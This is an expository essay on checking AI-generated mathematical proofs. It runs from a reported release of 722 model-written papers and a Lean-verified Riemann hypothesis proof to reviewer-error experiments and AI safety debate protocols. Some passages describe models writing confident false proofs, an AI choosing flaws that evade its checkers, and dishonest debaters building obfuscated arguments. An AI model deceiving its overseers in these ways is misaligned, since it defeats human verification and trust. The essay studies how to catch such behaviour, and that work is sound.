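If readers had checked all 722 papers and missed nothing, the release would have contained one original fatal error. If they had checked a random 50, one error would suggest a rate of 2 per cent, or about 14 in the whole release. If they had also missed half of the fatal errors in those 50, the estimate would double to about 29. Any estimate from a single discovery is very rough, and the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller, so the count establishes only a minimum.

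Readers also went first to papers on famous problems, as the reception of the release's best-known result shows. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who had done this would win an instant Fields Medal, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Within days, an outsider had rerun the paper's Lean proof, the number theorist Frank Calegari had discussed the result, and other authors had written a follow-up paper. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts was also on a prominent topic, a case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. An equally serious error in a less famous paper could go unnoticed for years.

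Outsiders also cannot work out the error rate from what OpenAI disclosed about its failures. The model did not solve most of the 4,000 problems, and in February models had written confident proofs of problems they could not solve, so someone or something had to separate good attempts from bad ones. If the model had solved 335 problems and OpenAI's filter had let through one in a hundred of the model's 3,665 failures, about 37 of the 372 results that passed would be wrong, or one in ten. The Lean proofs rule out an error rate this high for the results they cover. For the rest, a reader would need to know how the filter worked, and Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure.

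### Too few readers

The crowd that checked Deolalikar's manuscript in 2010 spent about twelve weeks of expert time on it. At that rate, the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs would occupy a hundred experts full-time for about a year. This comparison is crude because Deolalikar's paper was unusually vague and attracted more readers than it needed. A short counterexample might take an afternoon to check, and counterexamples account for about a fifth of the results in the October release.

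Yet some of the new papers were at least as hard to read as Deolalikar's. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found that OpenAI had solved one of his favourite problems. He tried to read the paper and told Lee that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. Lee adds that refereeing a long technical paper can take years.

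Spreading readers over many papers also removes the redundancy that helped in 2010. In a hypothetical case, 400 manuscripts each contain one flaw, and 40 readers each have an even chance of finding the flaw in any paper they study. If all 40 read the same paper, they are practically certain to find its flaw. If each reads a different one, they will find about 20 flaws, and 360 papers will have no reader. A real crowd would do worse, because readers are not interchangeable and some subjects have only a handful of specialists.

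Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, described three choices for a mathematician who wants to use one of the results: read work that may be wrong, wait for other people to read it, or wait for someone to formalize it. Waiting for others is reasonable for each person, but if everyone waits, nobody checks the work.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

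The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who campaign against what they see as AI's threat to their subject, condemned the release on October 7. They said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power. They urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted their statement.

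Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, dismissed the first of these points by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those bizarre identities. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to the theorems themselves, but the mathematicians who complained about the October release were mostly objecting to the work of finding out which results were true. Ramanujan sent Hardy only a few pages of results, and Hardy could decide what to do with them.

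OpenAI had asked for advice, and an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study issued guidelines in the week before the release, after hearing from hundreds of researchers. OpenAI adopted several of them, including a public history of revisions, but rejected another. The group had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI answered in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists more quickly. It promised to publish more Lean proofs as they became available, write clearer papers, and pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results.

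After the withdrawals, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, would try to correct mistakes promptly and would withdraw any paper it could not fix. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts.

OpenAI withdrew the three papers quickly and openly, which is more than some human authors and journals have managed. However, the spokesperson's answer covers what happens after someone finds an error, and the complaint was about who has to find the errors. Human authors usually spend months on a paper before asking anyone else to spend days on it, which limits how much others have to check. That limit disappears when a paper costs only a few hundred dollars of computing to produce. The promised workshops will probably help most with the major results, which already have readers. Formalizing the several hundred less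 prominent papers before release, or paying specialists to referee them, would do more good for those papers.

### The Riemann hypothesis: dozens of checkers, no readers

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November avoided this shortage because nobody had to read it. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code and a four-page note on November 20. Volunteers had checked the proof by the following afternoon. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their methods. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users maintain.

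They followed four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for any AI-generated proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before the proof existed.
2. Does the code compile? Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, according to Torres. Dozens of people then did the same and obtained identical files of the raw proof.
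3. Does the code prove that statement? A long program could quietly redefine a term, such as the zeta function, so that the theorem became trivial. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Volunteers ran the raw proof through Lean's own checker and several others, which different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

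They ran these last checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, so any malicious instructions hidden in the 17 million lines could not interfere with the checks.

In November every checker examined the entire proof, whereas Wiles's referees each took a chapter and the readers of 2010 went to the pages they understood. Rerunning one program forty times would repeat any bug in it, just as readers with the same training may share a blind spot. Running different programs guards against this, because a false proof would have to exploit a separate bug in each one. Only the statement needed human judgement. It is a few lines long, and specialists had examined it when they had no stake in this proof.

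The episode also shows how strongly fame determines what people check, even when checking mostly means running software. On November 12, more than a month after OpenAI's October release, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for his last two questions on many of its Lean proofs. Too few people had cared to run them, whereas Alpöge's far larger proof passed the same tests within about a day.

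Mathematicians are now trying to read Alpöge's proof. *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked* (Torres, 2026) reports that Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project on November 24 in a guest post on Tao's blog. They want to bring the checking and simplifying into one place, produce a proof that people can follow, work out how it relates to earlier literature, and study any new mathematics it contains. The discussion is on a public forum, much as it was for Deolalikar's manuscript, but the participants already know that the theorem is true. If they find a step in their written version that does not follow, they will know that the mistake is in their account and that the code contains a correct version of the step.

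## Experiments on how many errors readers find, alone and in groups

Nobody knows how many flaws the readers of Deolalikar's manuscript missed, or how many remain in the manuscripts OpenAI has not withdrawn. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors in a document and counting how many each reader reports. Because most of these experiments used medical papers or software specifications, they are better evidence of how individual readers' misses combine in a group than of how often a mathematician overlooks a gap in a proof.

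### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added errors to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers from a general medical journal's database. The 221 who replied commented on two weaknesses on average. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the subject, the paper contained eight planted errors and no reviewer spotted more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the results. Reviewers who did not know they were in a study did no better or worse than the rest, so the low scores are probably not due to people taking less care over an exercise.

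A larger trial at the BMJ gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Those who responded found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent of them. Trained reviewers did slightly better on the second paper, finding about three major errors while untrained reviewers found about two, but the advantage had gone six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, also concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

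The reviewers noticed some errors far more often than others. They most often noticed a biased method of allocating patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40 per cent of the others did. Reviewers were worse at finding errors about the context of a study. Of the errors in these experiments, the one most like a gap in a proof is a conclusion that the results do not support. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an earlier experiment in which 68 per cent of the reviewers of a fictitious paper missed this error.

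These scores may understate what reviewers can do, because someone who has found one fatal error has little reason to look for eight more. One fatal error is also enough to reject a proof. But when a proof contains only one, it matters a lot that a typical reviewer overlooks two errors out of three.

### Mathematicians judging short proofs

Planting errors in proofs is harder, because mathematicians may disagree about whether a step is an error. For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident. The experimenters then showed those who had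 accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds.

That last result is a problem for collective checking, which relies on a reader who finds an error being able to persuade the others. These mathematicians may not have understood the objection, or they may have understood it and thought the missing detail too easy to need writing down. Either way, the outcome of a vote on the argument would have depended on how many applied mathematicians took part.

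Such disagreement may be less common than the study by Inglis and colleagues suggests. They tested only one argument, which may have been unusually borderline. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on those that used standard methods. Participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but regarded both as atypical.

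### How readers' misses combine

Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first reader finds a given flaw, *p*₂ the chance that the second does, and so on up to *p*ₙ. If the readers' successes are independent, the miss probability is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If twelve readers each have an independent 0.2 chance of finding a flaw, the probability that they all miss it is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. A group can therefore be good at finding flaws even when each reader is poor at it.

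Now suppose that half the flaws are easy, with each reader having a 0.4 chance of finding any one of them, and the other half are hidden from everyone in the group. The average reader still finds a fifth of all flaws, as before. Twelve readers will all miss a given easy flaw only about once in 460 times, since 0.6¹² is about 0.002, but they will miss every hidden one. About half the flaws therefore survive, and the same would be true with 1,200 readers.

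Readers can miss the same flaws even when they work in separate rooms, because the same flaws are hard for all of them. When readers have similar abilities and some errors are harder to find than others, a group always finds fewer errors than its members' average score would suggest. If each BMJ reviewer had a 30 per cent chance of finding each major error, three of them would together find 66 per cent. Since some errors were much harder to notice than others, three real reviewers would probably find fewer.

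### Inspection by parallel teams

Software engineers have measured this effect directly. Large software projects usually begin with a requirements document, which describes what the system must do, and a team inspects it for faults before programming starts. In *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed giving the same document to several independent teams and merging their lists of faults. They concluded from a pilot study that this was a cost-effective way to find faults.

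Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, then tested the method with nine teams and a document that contained planted faults. The document described a railway traffic control system, and each team of three final-year students had six hours to read it. On average, a team found 35 per cent of the 99 faults. The nine teams together found 78 per cent, so all 27 readers missed the other 22 faults.

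Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi repeated the experiment in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* with much shorter documents, one for a costume shop's ordering system and one for an automatic missile launcher. They also tested less experienced students, who had taken only two basic programming courses. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula for independent misses to the average score of one team.

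| Document and readers | Teams | Faults found by one team | Faults found by all teams | Prediction if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, final-year students | 9 | 35% | 78% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 7 | 39% | 83% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 8 | 36% | 76% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, beginners | 7 | 20% | 59% | 79% |
| Costume shop, beginners | 8 | 23% | 62% | 88% |

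More teams always found more faults, but every group fell well short of the prediction. Lack of time does not seem to explain the shortfall, at least for the costume shop, because final-year students given 40 minutes did about as well as those given 20.

In the first costume-shop experiment, all seven teams missed the same three of the 18 faults. Going by the paper's numbered list, all three were omissions. For example, the document didn't specify what an invoice should contain. At least five teams found each of five other faults, four of which were inconsistencies between lines of the document. Readers can see an inconsistency on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there. Deolalikar's proof also had an omission, a property he never defined, and strong readers took about a week to isolate it.

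Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded one experiment because the instructor had not told the students to look for missing information and functions, and the students found only a few faults of those kinds. The experiment is still useful to anyone organising a group of checkers, because one incomplete instruction gave every team the same blind spot.

Kantorowitz and colleagues also fitted a simple model to their results. In the model, a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding the easiest fault, and this chance falls steadily to zero for harder faults. The team cannot find any faults beyond that point. The model fits if final-year students can find at most about 80 per cent of the faults and beginners about 60 per cent. It predicts that one team of final-year students will find 36 per cent of the faults, which is very close to the experimental result. Adding teams brings a group closer to its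 maximum but does not raise that maximum. The exact maximums are uncertain, because an eighth team might have found a fault that seven had missed.

### Variety of expertise

To raise the maximum share of flaws it can find, a group needs readers who notice different kinds of flaws. Suppose half of a proof's possible flaws are algebraic and half are analytic. An algebraist finds all the algebraic flaws and none of the analytic ones, and an analyst does the reverse. Two algebraists together still miss half of the flaws. Two readers who each find half, with independent misses, would together miss a quarter. An algebraist and an analyst together miss none, even though each alone finds only half, like the other readers.

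One imperfect specialist can help more than many similar readers. In the example where twelve readers cannot see half the flaws, twelve more of the same kind would find almost nothing new, but one person who finds 60 per cent of the hidden flaws would reduce the share that survives from about 50 per cent to about 20 per cent.

An organiser can also create variety by giving readers different tasks. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) describes an experiment that divided 48 graduate students into teams of three. Some teams read with no set method or with a general checklist, while in others each member followed a different procedure for finding a particular class of faults. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) gives the detection rates from this work as 32.5 per cent with no set method,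 36.5 per cent with a checklist and 51.5 per cent with the specialised procedures. Those procedures were more systematic as well as more varied, so variety may explain only part of the improvement.

The experiment in *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* separates these explanations better. Working alone, 23 students at Ohio State University inspected software specifications for naturally occurring defects. The experimenters then merged the students' lists to form teams on paper. Pairs that combined a computer science major with an electrical engineering major did no better than pairs who shared a major. However, teams did better when some members used a checklist and others built a model of the specification for software to run through test scenarios.

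The experimenters attributed this to the students' similar knowledge, since both majors had attended the same training and read the same documents. In one set of pairs, a reader missed 39 per cent of defects on average, and the experimenters attributed 34 of those 39 percentage points to missing knowledge and only 5 to random lapses. That division is rough, because they assumed that a reader lacked the knowledge to find a defect unless the reader had found others of the same type and in the same part of the document. Still, it suggests that readers from different departments may not be different enough if they all examine a proof in the same way. The readers in 2010 differed in method as well as speciality. Some examined the logic, others tried the argument on XORSAT, and Tao tried to write down exact definitions.

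An author's reputation can also lead readers to miss the same errors, because they all see the same famous name. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, supposedly by fellow mathematicians or by undergraduates. Their verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author, though nine people are too few to show how large the effect is. Voevodsky thought that trust in him had helped his own error go undetected.

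Readers also tend to skip the same pages. Greiffenhagen, in a study of how mathematicians check papers for correctness, cites earlier work showing that when they want to use a paper in their research, they look for key passages that might help them and do not usually read it from start to end. A hundred such readers may therefore all read a paper's main idea while hardly any read a routine estimate on page 60, the kind of passage that contained Babai's error.

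### Whether the readers should talk

The parallel teams worked separately, whereas the readers of Deolalikar's manuscript could see one another's comments. Software teams traditionally meet after their members have read a document alone, because they believe discussion will reveal faults nobody had noticed. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, by Porter, Toman and colleagues, describes conflicting evidence on this. One author estimated that about 25 per cent of faults are first found in the meeting, but an industrial study of 50 design inspections found only about 5 per cent. In a controlled experiment, teams found similarly few new faults in their meetings, and this gain was offset by their failure to record some faults that a member had already found.

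*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists several reasons why meetings work less well than expected. Some people leave the work to others, go along with the majority or keep quiet for fear of asking a stupid question. The commenter who spotted the problem with tuples in 2010 hesitated for a similar reason.

But the 2010 discussion did more than combine readers' separate findings, because one finding led to another. A flaw in an obscure proof may not be visible until somebody has worked out what the proof means, whereas a fault in a costume shop's requirements is usually visible to anyone who reads the right lines. It is probably sensible for readers to record their doubts alone before discussing them, so that the early comments don't steer everyone.

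### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in its software. Netscape started one in 1995, and many large technology companies now run them. Participants choose what to examine, much as mathematicians do.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, used data from bug bounty programmes to test the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that enough readers will find every bug. They found that any one researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so a company keeps needing new people with different skills. Newly launched programmes also draw researchers away from older ones, even though bugs found later earn higher rewards on average. Readers of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October may likewise deal with the famous results and move on to the next release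 before anyone opens the rest.

A detection rate cannot be calculated from these data because nobody knows how many bugs the software originally contained. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), the benefits of these programmes remain hard to quantify. The number of participants may also overstate the number of capable checkers. *Bug Bounties*, an article on the recruitment site Dice, cites an MIT paper's claim that most participants lack the necessary skill and that a few experts find the important flaws. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what happened with Li's attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

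### Estimating how many errors remain

If two readers work independently, the overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. This technique, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and later check what fraction of a new catch is marked.

Suppose one reader reports 20 errors in a manuscript and a second reports 15, with 10 errors on both lists. The second reader found half of the errors the first reader reported. If she also found half of all the errors, her 15 are half the total, so there are 30. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so about five remain unfound. In general, if the readers find *a* and *b* errors and have *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

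This estimate is too low when some errors are invisible to both readers. If the manuscript had another 30 errors that neither could see, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 60. The estimate can be too high when the readers notice different kinds of errors. If one concentrates on algebra and the other on analysis, they might have only one error in common, and the formula would give 300. Differences between readers therefore help a group find more errors but make this estimate less reliable.

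Inspectors have used such estimates to decide whether a document needs another reading. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes a simpler method, which is to compare the number of defects found with the historical average. A high number suggests that the document is poor, and a low number suggests that the inspection was poor. But the number may look normal if careless readers inspect a bad document. Porter, Toman and colleagues planned to use capture–recapture at AT&T, but noted that it relies on strong statistical assumptions and needs at least two reviewers who find some of the same defects. They also planned to record defects that turned up later in testing and use, which is slower but more accurate.

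A proof usually has too few fatal flaws for this method to work. If two readers both find the only flaw anyone has reported, the formula gives a total of one, which is no evidence that the rest of the proof is sound. Checkers could instead compare their lists of wrong constants, misprints and small gaps to learn how thoroughly they had read. The 99 per cent judgement on the Kepler proof would have had a firmer basis if two groups of referees had kept separate lists. However, Li's paper showed that small errors are a poor guide to deep ones.

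### What carries over to research proofs

These detection rates should not be applied to mathematicians checking long proofs, because the conditions differ. The students had between 20 minutes and six hours, while Nick Katz spent a summer on one chapter of Wiles's proof. Mathematicians can also question the author and apply the "proves too much" test, which these students could not do. On the other hand, the students' documents were far easier to understand than a research proof. Readers in every experiment also had the whole document, whereas readers who see only fragments may be unable to notice that two parts conflict.

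Planted errors also differ from natural ones in ways that probably make the results too optimistic. An experimenter can plant only errors that somebody already knows how to recognise. Kantorowitz and colleagues counted only the faults they had planted, so students were not penalised for reporting imaginary ones. In a proof, the author or another reader has to spend time checking every false alarm. A simple count also treats repairable and fatal errors alike, although *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) gives examples of both in accepted proofs.

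Two findings do carry over. Readers' misses overlap, and an average score for individual readers does not show by how much. This is a reason to doubt that a proof is safe because many people have read it, unless those people differed in what they knew and how they read. It also suggests that before relying on a group to check AI-generated proofs, a developer could test it on proofs with planted gaps, record which gaps every reader missed, and recruit people who can find them. As Kantorowitz and colleagues point out, such a test is valid only to the degree that the planted errors resemble the real ones. They may well resemble an honest author's errors, but an AI system trying to deceive its checkers would have a strong reason to choose a flaw unlike any they had been tested on.

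## Theory: when checking small parts can certify a whole argument

Suppose that one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and a reader checks 20 steps at random. The reader has a 2 per cent chance of finding the bad step, and would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 per cent chance. If a tenth of the steps were wrong, 20 checks would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one bad step, however long the argument was. Spot checks of the Kepler proof had the same weakness when errors were rare. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have known how to avoid this weakness by changing the way the proof is written.

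### Making one error show up in many places

Suppose a checker tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 steps to decide whether to select it, and then learns whether the selection contains an odd number of bad steps. If any steps are bad, half of all possible selections contain an odd number of them, so each check exposes a flawed argument half the time. Ten checks all miss the flaw about once in a thousand times, however long the argument is.

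To be sure that an ordinary proof has no false step, a checker has to read every step. A probabilistically checkable proof lets the checker become nearly as sure by reading it in a few places. In the simplest version, a computer turns the steps into equations and writes out a table of sums, each combining many of the equations. One false equation makes half of the sums wrong. An author could try to hide the error by filling the table with invented entries, so the checker also tests whether the entries are consistent with one another. For a proof of 1,000 steps, a table with an entry for every possible selection of steps would be impossibly long, so shorter constructions use polynomials instead. Two different polynomials of degree ten have the same value at no more than ten points, so among any 1,000 points, their values differ at 990 or more.

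Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* describes a checker that reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Every valid theorem has a proof that the checker always accepts. If the theorem is invalid, the checker rejects any supposed proof with at least some fixed probability, and repeating the check makes the chance of wrongly accepting one as small as desired. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the theorem has a proof, though the author's original version may still have contained a gap.

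*Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) emphasizes that all this depends on the format of the proof. Ordinary prose has the wrong format. When one of OpenAI's October manuscripts had +1 in place of −1, the mistake did not alter the surrounding pages. Copying the bad line throughout the manuscript would have exposed it, but that required already knowing which line was bad. Converting a proof into the right format also requires starting with a proof in a formal language, which a proof assistant can usually check in full.

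Arguments that rely on human judgement pose a deeper problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about this kind of checking are false for computations that consult a "black box", which answers questions but whose workings nobody can write down. One such question is whether a court would enforce clause 190 of a contract. No equation connects the answer to the rest of the argument, so a wrong answer may not cause a detectable error anywhere else. However, efficient checking becomes possible again if two systems compete.

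### Letting an opponent choose the step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the problem of counting prime numbers to show how checking small parts can certify a whole argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that 15 is right, so he disputes the 11. Alice then claims six primes from 51 to 75 and five from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the five. Because her numbers have to add up, whenever a total is false at least one of its parts is false too, and Bob can dispute that part. After about seven rounds, Alice has to claim that a particular number, such as 99, is prime when it is not. The judge has only had to do a few additions and test whether one number is prime.

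The same method takes ten rounds for a 1,000-step calculation, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one step. The judge then needs to check only that step, provided that Bob always knows which half is wrong. Random checking would need hundreds of checks to do as well. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and replies, but the judge follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate their moves but can see who has won.

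Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about an inference simple enough for the judge to assess. If Alice loses on that inference, she can't move on to another step, because she has committed to Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about whether people could judge such debates.

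Their theorem describes which problems debate can settle. A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle the problems in P. If one AI system proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can settle those in NP. Each further exchange lets the judge settle more problems, and a polynomial number of exchanges is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

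The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. To catch Alice, Bob has to know the correct number of primes in every range. For numbers up to 300 binary digits long, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform. They call it an empirical question whether lying in a real debate is harder than refuting a lie.

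With debaters this powerful, the judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a circuit of about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that she got wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits of the address, the output Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs, or 23 bits in all. The paper proves that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. At least in theory, then, the main obstacle is finding a gate that Alice got wrong, rather than the judge's time.

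### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what they meant by a word, so Barnes and Christiano required debaters to state definite claims. To catch shifts of meaning, they also let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

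Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. At the early branches of these arguments, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to examine every statement. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

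They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors without revealing them, and the example assumes that neither debater can find them. The honest debater argues that the number has prime factors because the test shows it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater can say that at least one of these two claims is false, but she can't always tell which. If she could, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor.

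The dishonest debater can likewise complain that one step of the honest debater's proof is wrong but that he does not know which. If the debate continues, both arguments break up into many small claims. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If two of the ranges do contain a factor, 998 of his claims are true.

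In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other says must contain an error somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Telling the two apart can take about as many checks as there are steps, in which case the debate saves the judge no work.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could probably see through the RSA example. Proving that the test works is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is meaningful evidence, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence. They found no such difference in the physics debates. An obfuscated argument isn't the debater's real reason for believing the answer, but this may not distinguish it from an honest one, because honest experts often rely on intuitions built up over many problems and also have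 to construct a separate argument for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, honest arguments less than half complete already contained around 30 statements, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

This evidence is informal. It comes from a small group that changed the rules as it went along, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. The theoretical conclusion is firmer. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are conclusions with a polynomial-length written argument that a randomized checker can verify in polynomial time. Theorists generally believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

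### Writing the whole argument out

An obfuscated argument can hide its flaw because most of the argument stays unwritten. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, one debater, Alice, must write out every step of an argument that a very patient person could check. The other debater, Bob, reads it all and names one bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob's work takes little longer than doing the computation himself, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

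That result treats human judgement as exact. In another version, Alice gives a probability for each judgement. For example, she might say there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would find a serious flaw in a certain study's methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4. This saves effort only if small changes in the probabilities have little effect on the final answer. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its judgements to be right would require so many raters that the protocol would save nothing.

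A person or an AI system also has to write the full text. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean show that an AI system can write a mathematical argument in this much detail. In other subjects, an AI system may reach a correct conclusion for which no written argument of manageable length exists, and doubly-efficient debate does not cover such cases.

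### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

The protocol in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, lets a critic express doubt without naming a bad step. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
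4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges the claim that remains.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she named it wrongly. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. Each round's scoring also compares Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave earlier for the claim Alice has just divided, so he can't call a claim doubtful and then accept everything that supports it.

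Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She can profit only if she knows something about where the flaw is, so Bob can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same odds, Alice gains 0.1 every time she says "too low".

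That difference rewards honesty, but it becomes very small in a long argument that needs every step. With 1,000 steps, Alice would gain only 0.001 for a sound argument and an average of zero for a flawed one. The main theorem therefore includes a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing.

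For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Critics would have to overturn 50 of the 200 to remove the majority. If they picked the 50 at random, each study would have a 1/4 chance of being picked, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 4 per cent of the time. If a claim instead needs all ten of its subclaims, critics have to overturn only one. Picked at random, each subclaim has a 1/10 chance of being that one, so ρ is 10. Dividing such a claim three times gives 1,000 parts, and a developer would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal, no better than if Bob chose parts at random. With ρ equal to 4, the number would be about 64.

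An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims does well against any Bob. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can always limit her average gain with comparable computing effort. Calling his effort comparable is generous, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q* for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. If the stability condition fails, Alice still does not benefit from false arguments, but true ones may be rejected too.

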